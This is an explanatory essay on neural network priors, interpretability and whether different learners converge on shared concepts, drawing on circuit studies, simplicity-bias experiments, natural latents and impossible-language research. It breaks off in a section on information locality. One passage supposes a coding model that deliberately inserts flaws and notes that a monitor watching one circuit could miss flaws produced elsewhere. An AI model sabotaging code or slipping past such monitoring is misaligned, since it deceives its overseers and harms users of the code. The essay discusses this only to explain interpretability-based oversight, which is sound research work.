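# Shared cognitive priors in AI models, and whether their internal structure is hierarchical or messy

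## What do "prior", "hierarchical" and "messy" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Developers know how they trained the networks that now translate text, write code and label photographs, but they mostly do not know how those networks do it. Some researchers expect capable networks to share the same basic assumptions about the world, perhaps the ones people have. Others expect a neat arrangement that could be written out as rules, or a tangle that nobody could write out. Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

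### The parts of a network

The smallest working part of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In symbols, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). With weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −4, the inputs 3 and 1 give an output of 1, while the inputs 1 and 1 give 0. Many newer networks replace the sharp cut-off at zero with a smoother one. A layer is a set of neurons working side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is the network's representation of that input.

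A training program sets the weights. It starts from random values, feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. After many adjustments, the network performs well without anyone having chosen any particular weight.

Language models use a design called the transformer. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer then updates these lists in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. For each token, it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings over a mixture of their information weighted by the scores, so the position holding "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. Several of these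 operations, called attention heads, run in parallel. Second, a block of ordinary neurons processes each position separately.

Neither step overwrites the list. Each one computes a new list and adds it to the old one:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + neurons(x).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to this sum, layer 40 can directly use what layer 3 added, without the layers in between having to pass it along. The fixed order of the layers therefore does not show that each layer builds only on the one just before it.

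### What a prior is

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and has to continue the sequence. Doubling gives 32, but another rule fits the same five numbers and gives 31. It counts the largest number of regions a disc can be cut into by straight lines joining every pair of points on its edge, starting with one point and adding one each time.

Both rules fit all five numbers, so the data do not favour either one. A learner's prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit equally well, and here it makes the learner answer 32. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rules after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one rule predicted the data than the other. Here that factor is 1, so the odds do not change.

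A network's starting odds result from its design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Nobody writes them down, so we have to discover them by seeing what the trained network does in cases that its data left open. Two networks that both answer 32 have the same bias on this question, but they may compute that answer in quite different ways.

### Features, circuits and ablation

Much of the vocabulary for those internal routes comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which reported on thousands of hours spent examining individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. *Zoom In* uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Mathematically, a feature is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, or sometimes just one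 neuron.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars. Its incoming weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part, so a person can read the weights to see how the neuron detects cars.

Researchers test such a reading by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, for instance by fixing its output at zero, and seeing what changes. If switching off the wheel neurons stops the car neuron from activating but doesn't affect the dog neurons, that supports the idea that the car neuron relies on the wheel neurons. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another part may do the same job.

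### Hierarchical, decomposable, messy

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, defined a hierarchy as a system of subsystems, each of which is itself a hierarchy, down to a lowest level that the analyst chooses. No part needs to be in command of another. Cells, tissues and organs form a hierarchy in this sense, as do the words, sentences and chapters of a book. In a neural network, "hierarchical" can mean that features combine simpler features, as wheels and windows combine into a car. It can also mean that concepts form a family tree, with terriers under dogs and dogs under animals. A network could have either kind of hierarchy without the other.

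Simon's second idea was near-decomposability, which he explained with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between cubicles within a room let through much more. In his numerical example, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles of one room at a rate of 100, and between cubicles of different rooms at a rate of 1 or 2. If temperatures start out random, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over several days the rooms even out too, and by then one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. So in the short run each part behaves nearly independently, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through an aggregate, here the average temperature.

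*Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on Simon's essay, defines the limiting case, a fully decomposable system, as one whose behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. For a network, near-decomposability would mean that a researcher could study one group of neurons while replacing the rest with a few summary numbers. These groups need not match the components specified in the network's architecture. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not split naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

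Many weak links between parts can together outweigh a strong one. Olah and colleagues describe a few strong connections into each curve-detecting neuron and a long tail of small ones whose role they did not know. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 100 and a thousand weights of about 1, all on equally active inputs. If the thousand have random signs, they mostly cancel and contribute something like 30. If they all push the same way, they contribute 1,000. You can't tell which case holds by looking at the weights one by one. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, had a similar worry about complex systems in general. He thought Simon was a little optimistic, because the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. He suggested that such systems may be both decomposable and non-decomposable.

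Simon also argued that hierarchies should be common, using the example of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted. One has to start over whenever he puts down an unfinished watch. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then combines these ten at a time into larger units, so an interruption only undoes the unit he is working on. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each part, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things that evolve should therefore tend to consist of stable sub-assemblies. The argument may not carry over to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and a half-trained network does not lose its progress when training pauses.

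"Messy" is the least precise of the three words. A messy system has many redundant, overlapping or interfering pieces that no short description covers. Simon gives an example of a short description: he describes a square of 64 letters completely in 35 symbols, because the same blocks recur in it. An array with no such repetition is its own shortest description. Messiness in this sense is a matter of degree, and it does not rule out every kind of analysis. A patient researcher might still test ten thousand unrelated special cases one at a time, even though they have no short description.

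### Three claims that do not imply one another

The subject involves three separate claims. The shared-prior claim is that capable learners favour the same generalisations, possibly those that people favour. The symbolic-form claim is that someone could rewrite the inside of a trained network as a clean arrangement of symbols and rules. The separable-parts claim is only that parts which can be described and tested separately explain the network's behaviour, even if the list of parts is long and untidy.

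The imaginary pairs of networks below show why evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, though people often treat it as if it were.

| Imaginary pair of networks | Shared prior? | Symbolic form? | Separable parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue the sequence with 32, each through a tangle of interfering units | Yes | No | No |
| One contains a tidy doubling rule, the other a tidy circle-counting rule | No | Yes | Yes |
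| Both answer 32, using thousands of special-case detectors that work independently | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each runs its own short set of equations in which every variable constantly drives every other | No | Yes | No |

Three bodies attracting one another by gravity are a familiar example of the last row. The equations for their motion fit on one line each, but nobody can work out the path of one body while ignoring the other two.

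Most experimental work bears on the separable-parts claim, which the field of mechanistic interpretability studies. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations of models. The paper bases the field on the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. A thoroughly messy network would be a counterexample to this hypothesis.

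### "Always more messy than you think"

*Zoom In* makes the optimistic case in three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and researchers can understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. The third, known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The paper models this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and notes that Schwann's third was badly wrong. Universality has the least support of the paper's three claims, and the paper describes that support as anecdotal.

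The evidence for features and circuits was better. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "expected to find something quite messy" and instead found structure, often with symmetry. To test the curve detectors, they generated images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs, the response passed from one curve detector to the next. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original. This last test is the most impressive, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass it.

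They also reported untidy findings. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no common property that explains the combination. If two of these polysemantic neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The curve detectors are in the early layers of an image network, where order is easiest to find, and a few good examples cannot show what fraction of a network is like them.

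In late 2022, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger opened a short exchange on an AI safety forum with a post titled *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*. He used the example of whether future AI systems will run an explicit search through possible actions or do something more complicated. In such cases, he originally wrote, the truth is always "more messy than you think". He still defended using simple models, because a specific model, even a wrong one, gives predictions that one can check, while "something more complicated" predicts nothing in particular.

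One reply called the remark about mess exactly wrong. Its writer had gone into biology twelve years earlier expecting organisms to be uninterpretable, had found them far less messy than that, and thought the same was now happening with neural networks. The writer was very probably John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who described his start in systems biology, studying the bacterium *E. coli*, in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. *Book Review*, an essay on Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, describes the same change of mind. Its writer had once agreed with a biologist that evolution wires things together into a "giant spaghetti tower", and credits Alon's book with much of the change.

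Hubinger then conceded that "messy" was perhaps the wrong word and changed it to "weirder". The change matters because something can be both weird and orderly. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators recognised only afterwards. This fits the reply Hubinger had received, according to which the simple structure people find is often not the one they guessed beforehand, so the two were closer than their first sentences suggest.

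A third participant, who had experience of interpretability work, was less persuaded. They thought *Zoom In* should make people doubt both that networks are totally opaque and that they are easy to understand, but that beyond this, people's opinions mostly reflect what they already believed. They also proposed measuring simplicity by how much of a network's performance a manual of a given length can explain. For example, a network with 100 billion weights might predict text with an average error of 2 nats (a unit of information), while a readable 300-kilobyte manual accounts for performance at the slightly worse level of 2.5 nats. The figures were invented, but such a measure would at least let the two sides state their disagreement precisely.

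The biological analogy is also weakened by a selection effect that Simon had noticed sixty years earlier. He wrote that if some complex systems are not hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. Textbooks of biological mechanisms and galleries of circuits both contain the examples that researchers were able to understand. Simon thought that the world is hierarchic to a large extent, but he declined to say how much of that apparent hierarchy comes from the observer.

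### What depends on the answer

To find out why ordinary software did something, a person can look for the instruction that a programmer wrote. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that no such instruction exists when a generative model chooses one word over another. He repeats Chris Olah's saying that these systems are grown more than they are built. Anyone who wants to check a model from the inside therefore has to find the relevant parts first.

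Suppose a developer wants an alarm that goes off when a coding model is about to insert a flaw deliberately. If one separable circuit produces this behaviour, the alarm can monitor that circuit, and ablation can show whether it is the right one. If a hundred overlapping pieces can each produce the behaviour, an alarm on one of them misses the flaws that the others produce. The developer could still run behavioural tests, but these cover only the situations someone thought to try.

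Whether the alarm would work on the next model depends on universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. If that claim is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers will have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year".

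## Why would different learning systems share a bias at all?

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality, but theorists have offered two reasons to expect it. First, different networks may share a bias towards simple functions before they see any data. Second, the world may contain a limited number of useful concepts that any good predictor ends up learning.

### A bias towards simple functions

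A Boolean function takes a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. With 3 inputs there are 2³ = 8 combinations, so a table of eight outputs describes the function completely. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. The table 00000000 describes the function that always returns no, and 01010101 describes the one that returns its last input. With 7 inputs the table has 128 rows, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

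Suppose a learner sees the right answers for 64 of those 128 rows. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit what it has seen, and on any unseen row, half of them give yes and half give no. Picking one of these functions at random would be no better than guessing, so the learner needs a prior to do better.

The shared bias most often proposed is a preference for short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces its table of inputs and outputs. The first million digits of pi look random but are simple in this sense, because a short program can print them. Short programs are also more likely to be produced by chance. Someone who writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a particular 10-bit program, and about a 1 in a million chance of producing a particular 20-bit one.

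Something similar happens in networks, with random weights in place of random bits. Let P(f) be the chance that a network with random weights computes f. Then, approximately,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. Nobody can compute K exactly, so experimenters use a stand-in, such as how far a standard compression method shrinks the table. The formula gives only an upper limit. A complex function cannot be likely, but a simple one may still be rare.

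Mingard (2025) tested the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, using small networks whose first-layer weights could only be −1, 0 or 1. With 4 inputs there are 65,536 possible functions. If all were equally likely, 100 million random networks would produce each one about 1,500 times. Instead, the constant functions came up most often, and 631 functions never came up. Many weight settings compute a constant function, while very few compute a complicated one.

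This could still be a side effect of whatever really makes networks generalise. To find out, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, changed the strength of the bias and watched what happened. They used ten-layer networks with 7 inputs, whose neurons apply a smooth S-shaped curve, and drew the starting weights from a bell curve. Raising its standard deviation from 1 to 8 weakens the bias. (In networks whose neurons cut off at zero, the spread of the starting weights makes hardly any difference.)

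Even a small weakening of the bias matters because there are so many complex functions. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), their combined probability is about 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, a random network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. With a = 0.9, the functions of complexity 110 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 10. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution at a standard deviation of 1. At a standard deviation of 8, random networks mostly computed complex functions, even though they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

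They then trained both kinds of network on 64 rows and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made clearly fewer errors. It tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the other network tended to learn functions that were too complex. On very complex targets, both did badly. Performance changed when the experimenters varied the bias, which is good evidence that the bias caused the difference, at least on toy problems. The paper, whose original title was a question, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

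The bias helps only if the targets are also simple. On average over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, every learner does equally badly on rows it has not seen.

### What training adds

P(f) describes networks with random weights, and gradient descent might override it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares gradient descent with picking at random from all the weight settings that label every training image correctly. Because guessing weights until some fit would take far too long, the paper uses a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the perfectly fitting settings reach each level of accuracy on new images.

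With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical random solution in Pakman and colleagues' basic network correctly labelled 28.5 per cent of new images, compared with 58.7 per cent for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap shrank by more than half between 30 and 600 images in all six combinations of network and dataset, though in one it grew again between 300 and 600. They conclude that gradient descent's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows.

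That conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap. On digits, the random solution made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio fell on the other dataset, photographs of clothing. The networks were also small, and every weight was either −1 or 1. So the design and gradient descent each supply part of the prior, but this experiment does not show how much each contributes in large models.

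Many developers also use weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. In Mingard's small networks, this amounts to a penalty on the length of the rule the network computes. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues more generally that keeping weights small is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for counting the regions of a disc divided by chords, the shortest program that outputs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 might output 31 next instead of 32.

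The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so the values of K in two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the interpreter. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that this guarantees little. For two fixed languages, the difference per symbol vanishes as a sequence grows, but for any one sequence, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as you like. The table of a 7-input function is 128 bits long, and most interpreters are longer, so the theorem is of no use in the experiments above.

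It is hard to derive a shared prior from simplicity alone. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that weighs every program by its length, and each extra bit halves the weight. Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, so two ideal learners that both favour simplicity can keep disagreeing even with unlimited data. He also doubts that simplicity makes these predictors reliable. The proof of their reliability requires only that they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and the same predictors can be written in a form that doesn't use description length.

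A function is simple for a network if it is short in the language of the network's own architecture, as parity shows. The parity function outputs yes when an odd number of its inputs are yes, and a programmer can write it in one line. In Mingard's small networks, each neuron checks one combination of conditions, and the network outputs yes if any check succeeds (or no, in half of the networks). In that language, the parity of 7 inputs takes 64 combinations of 7 conditions each, which makes it the most complex function. Networks trained to learn it never beat chance, and more examples made them worse. Parity over 4 of the inputs takes only 8 combinations, and with weight decay the network found exactly those 8.

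One such language may not suit every task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed curves in a transformer's neurons and attention with adjustable ones. They tuned the curves on one task, froze them, and trained new models from scratch on that task or a different one. Models with tuned curves learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than standard transformers. The improvements rarely carried over, except between close relatives such as addition and addition with the digits reversed, and many tuned designs did worse than the standard one on other tasks.

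With English text and computer code, the gains were small but transferred much better from one dataset to another. No single bias seems to be best for everything, though roughly the same one seems to suit ordinary text and code. Teney and colleagues also mention that most leading models for vision, language and speech are now transformers. If these models generalise alike, their common design may be much of the reason, and we could infer little from the similarity about learners with a different design, including brains.

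### Concepts that the world supplies

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, different learning systems agree because the world allows compact summaries that stay useful in many contexts, and many kinds of learner will converge on them. Temperature is the standard example. A container of gas has a huge number of moving molecules, but someone who knows the temperature of one part can ignore nearly all of that detail when predicting another part.

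If the hypothesis is right, shared concepts would also act as a shared prior in later learning. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Babies must therefore do nearly all the work of identifying what the word could refer to before they hear it. Two learners that already have the concept of a dog will generalise the same way from a single labelled dog.

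The paper turns part of this idea into mathematics. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, like the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. A latent Λ is natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
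- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either one is at most a small number of bits, ε.

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is flipped 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If the first half contains 310 heads, someone who does not know the bias will expect about 310 in the second half. Someone who knows it will expect 300, whatever happened in the first half, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in either half is typically within about two percentage points of the true bias. Redundancy would fail if each flip were treated as a separate variable, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

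The two conditions hold only approximately because there is a trade-off between them. If you state the bias to unlimited decimal places, it mediates perfectly, but 500 flips can't determine it that precisely. If you reduce it to "favours heads" or "favours tails", either half of the flips is nearly always enough to determine it, but mediation fails because a first half with 450 heads still gives you reason to expect more heads in the second half than a first half with 260 does. Rounding the bias to one or two decimal places leaves some error in both conditions.

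Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a related case, with two batches of 1,000 flips and every bias equally likely beforehand. Given one batch, the uncertainty about which side won the majority in the other averages 0.058 bits, since there is real doubt only when the coin is nearly fair, about 6 per cent of the time. Their first theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The theorem applies to any mediator and any redundant latent. Whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through the mediator, and that includes any latent that can be read off from either one.

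### What the translation theorem guarantees

In the main result, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model with its own latents. They divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign the same probability to every possible outcome, and in each model the latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

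The "if" half follows from the first theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. The "only if" half follows from Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He can use X₁ itself, which in our example is the plain list of the first 500 results, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from being told X₁ again. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of both, as the redundancy condition requires.

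The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse. Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, as the list of 500 results does. Each determines the other only if both are natural. Small errors in mediation and redundancy have a limited effect on the result, but the theorem assumes that the agents' predictions agree exactly. It also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

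Applying the theorem to neural networks leaves two further gaps. A natural latent need not exist for a given pair of observations, even approximately, and where one does exist, the theorem doesn't show that a learner will use it. The paper suggests informally that a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest adequate summary, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. This argument is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

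The important assumption for shared priors is that the two agents already make the same predictions. The theorem can explain why agents that predict alike have concepts in common, but not why they came to predict alike.

Existing AI systems may also agree simply because they learn from data shaped by people. According to the LessWrong essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, these systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world, as filtered by human instruments and theories. Two models trained on human photographs and writing could share concepts because people chose what to photograph and write about.

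### Convergence without a guarantee

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a weaker proposal and compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

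On this view, learners reach similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures. Some pressures are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from compression. An apple described atom by atom has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but its position, momentum and a few other variables are often all a learner needs. According to the post, even aliens should have arithmetic and approximate objects, but they should share "chair" or "promise" only if they study Earth or learn from human data. Other concepts may depend on the learner's senses, size or architecture.

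Concepts that converge in this way can agree on ordinary cases but diverge under strong optimisation, when something searches hard for inputs that score highly on one learner's version of the concept. The post's main example is image classifiers, which mostly agree with people until someone deliberately makes small changes to the picture. The main concern it raises is about the concept of goodness. A model's idea of good might stay reliable when powerful systems depend on it if the idea is natural in the strong sense, but if it matches the human idea only under the conditions of its training, the match could fail when the stakes are highest.

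The post argues that most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits the weaker hypothesis just as well. It says the same about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that separately trained networks are converging on a shared representation of reality.

Several commenters could not see a clear difference between the two hypotheses. One replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are more or less universal. If convergence needs only those, it is hard to distinguish a concept that all such learners reach from a feature of the world. Another used the post's own analogy to argue that wings evolved several times because physical laws make flight possible, so the convergence and the laws are aspects of the same phenomenon.

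A third commenter did find a difference. Whether things form a cluster depends on how you measure similarity, and colours that are close together in one standard colour system can be far apart in another. Natural abstractions seem to require one privileged measure of similarity, while the weaker hypothesis needs only learners that happen to use similar measures. The reply was that work on natural abstractions uses information theory, which does not depend on the choice of measure and can recover two underlying groups from data after a distortion has removed every visible cluster. The third commenter answered that nobody had yet shown this to work for concepts in general, and the discussion did not settle the matter.

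The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about changing a learner's senses, architecture or goals, because a natural concept should survive more of these changes. But a defender of natural abstractions can always say that a concept that didn't survive was never natural. The first commenter already guesses that "good" is not a natural concept.

Another commenter suggested training one learner on another's answers and checking whether it generalises as its teacher does, which would not require settling the definitions. If the student saw the teacher's answers for 64 of the 128 inputs to a 7-input function and then matched the other 64, it would have found the teacher's function among the 2⁶⁴ that fit the answers it saw. Luck could not explain that match, though a shared architecture might.

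## Do networks find easy what people find easy?

A prior matters only when the data fit more than one answer, so comparing the priors of networks and people requires finding such cases. Researchers have looked for them in language, vision and the basic concepts that babies seem to have very early. They mostly measure how much experience a learner needs to get something right, and which answer it chooses when two fit equally well.

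### Languages that nobody speaks

No known language puts its word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. The rule is easy to state, but human grammars seem to depend on phrases rather than on counting words. The linguist Noam Chomsky attributes this to an innate prior, Universal Grammar, which limits the languages a child can acquire. Linguists call a language outside those limits an impossible language. In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

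Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by building impossible versions of English, altering every sentence in a collection of text meant to resemble a child's experience of language. They trained new copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer with a little over 100 million weights, on each version. Every copy started from random weights, so no earlier training on ordinary English could affect the results.

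Their main alterations change word order. Applied to "The cat chased a small mouse", they give results like these:

| Variant | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | mouse The a chased small cat |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | small The mouse a chased cat |
| Local shuffle | A fixed reordering within each group of three | chased The cat mouse a small |
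| Even–odd shuffle | Every other word, then the words left out | The chased small cat a mouse |
| Reversal | Last word first | mouse small a chased cat The |

Another family of languages uses counting. Verbs lose their endings, and a separate marker shows whether they are singular or plural. In the natural version the marker comes right after the verb, as in "She clean S her very messy desk today". In the impossible version it comes four words later, as in "She clean her very messy desk S today".

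The team measured learning by perplexity, which is how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. Among the local shuffles, larger groups led to higher perplexity. The reversed languages came much closer to their natural counterpart, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

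The random shuffle is weak evidence of a prior, since no learner could predict a random order well. The counting languages are more informative. Kallini and colleagues found that the models predicted the marker most strongly when it stood right after the verb, but they also learned to predict it in the unnatural position. Counting four tokens was easier for them than counting four words. People probably don't perceive language in tokens, so they are unlikely to share this bias.

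The same team also copied the counting models' internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the processing of one with a singular subject, and checked where the swap changed the predicted marker. In all three models, the information about number stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the position just before the marker. The networks therefore used the same route for the natural and unnatural rules, though they learned the natural one sooner.

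### The same test in other languages

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the result holds beyond English by repeating the experiment in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that every model learned from the same content. Each real language was easier for the models than its own scrambled versions, except that Italian with every pair of tokens swapped was about as easy as real Italian. The separation was less clean across languages. For example, English scrambled in groups of three was easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. A simple classifier given only the perplexities sorted real from impossible languages with a score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

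They also tried noun phrases in orders that people could presumably learn but that no known language uses, such as adjective, number, determiner, noun ("small two these cats"). Perplexity did not separate these orders from real ones, but a test of how the models generalised favoured the real ones.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla reached a more negative conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (October 2025), a study of nine languages. They made 54 comparisons between a real language and an altered version of it. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of them, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Perplexity also varied much more from one language to another than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and all its altered versions, for example, were harder than every version of most other languages. They concluded that GPT-2 does not consistently separate possible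 languages from impossible ones.

The 28 comparisons that went the expected way were spread unevenly across the alterations. Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, while full reversal and exchanging the first and third tokens of each sentence each did so in only two. The exchange leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so it might barely affect even a learner with a strong prior. Without these two alterations, 24 of the remaining 36 comparisons go the expected way, though dropping the worst results afterwards can improve any score. The count also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. The computing time that Ziv and colleagues report implies one training run per dataset, so it is hard to know how many of the small differences would remain with a different random start.

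Their set-up also differed from the earlier ones. They used Wikipedia text, split it into tokens at spaces, and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They accept that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a real link between learnability and human language should not depend on them. However, the tokeniser and the training schedule help determine which generalisations a learner favours, so they are part of the network's prior.

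### Hard limits and soft preferences

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that GPT-2's successes with impossible languages matter more than its failures. Every learner does badly on some data, so GPT-2's poor results on scrambled text prove little. They say the fixed shuffle is hard because it amounts to a different random language for each sentence length. But if GPT-2 can learn reversed or counting languages and people cannot, they argue, then GPT-2 is not a model of how people learn.

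Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiment, replied in April 2026 with *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They point out that every altered version of English in that experiment was harder to learn than English, while Bowers and Mitchell had counted only two. Both descriptions are partly right, since the remaining differences were real but small. Their main reply is that a network's biases are soft, meaning that they make some languages slower to learn without ruling any out.

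Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a counting rule, and each sentence it reads is twice as likely under that rule as under the natural one. After ten sentences the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A learner with a hard limit gives the counting rule zero probability, and no number of sentences will change that.

People may not have hard limits either. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite view, because the two kinds of rule engaged different brain regions. Adults learning a few rules in a laboratory are also not much like children learning a first language. Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for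 investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical. So these studies compare a difficulty measured in networks with one mostly assumed in people.

### A preference for nearby clues

Kallini and colleagues suspected that the bias they had found was towards information locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to stand close together. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this into a quantity they could measure. Their m-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token y for a reader who remembers only the m − 1 tokens before it, written c:

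H = −Σ P(c, y) log P(y | c).

After "once upon a", the next word is almost certainly "time". In a scrambled version of the sentence, the three words before "time" may be much less help in predicting it. The team used only reversible alterations, so a sentence's total uncertainty stayed the same and only its local uncertainty changed.

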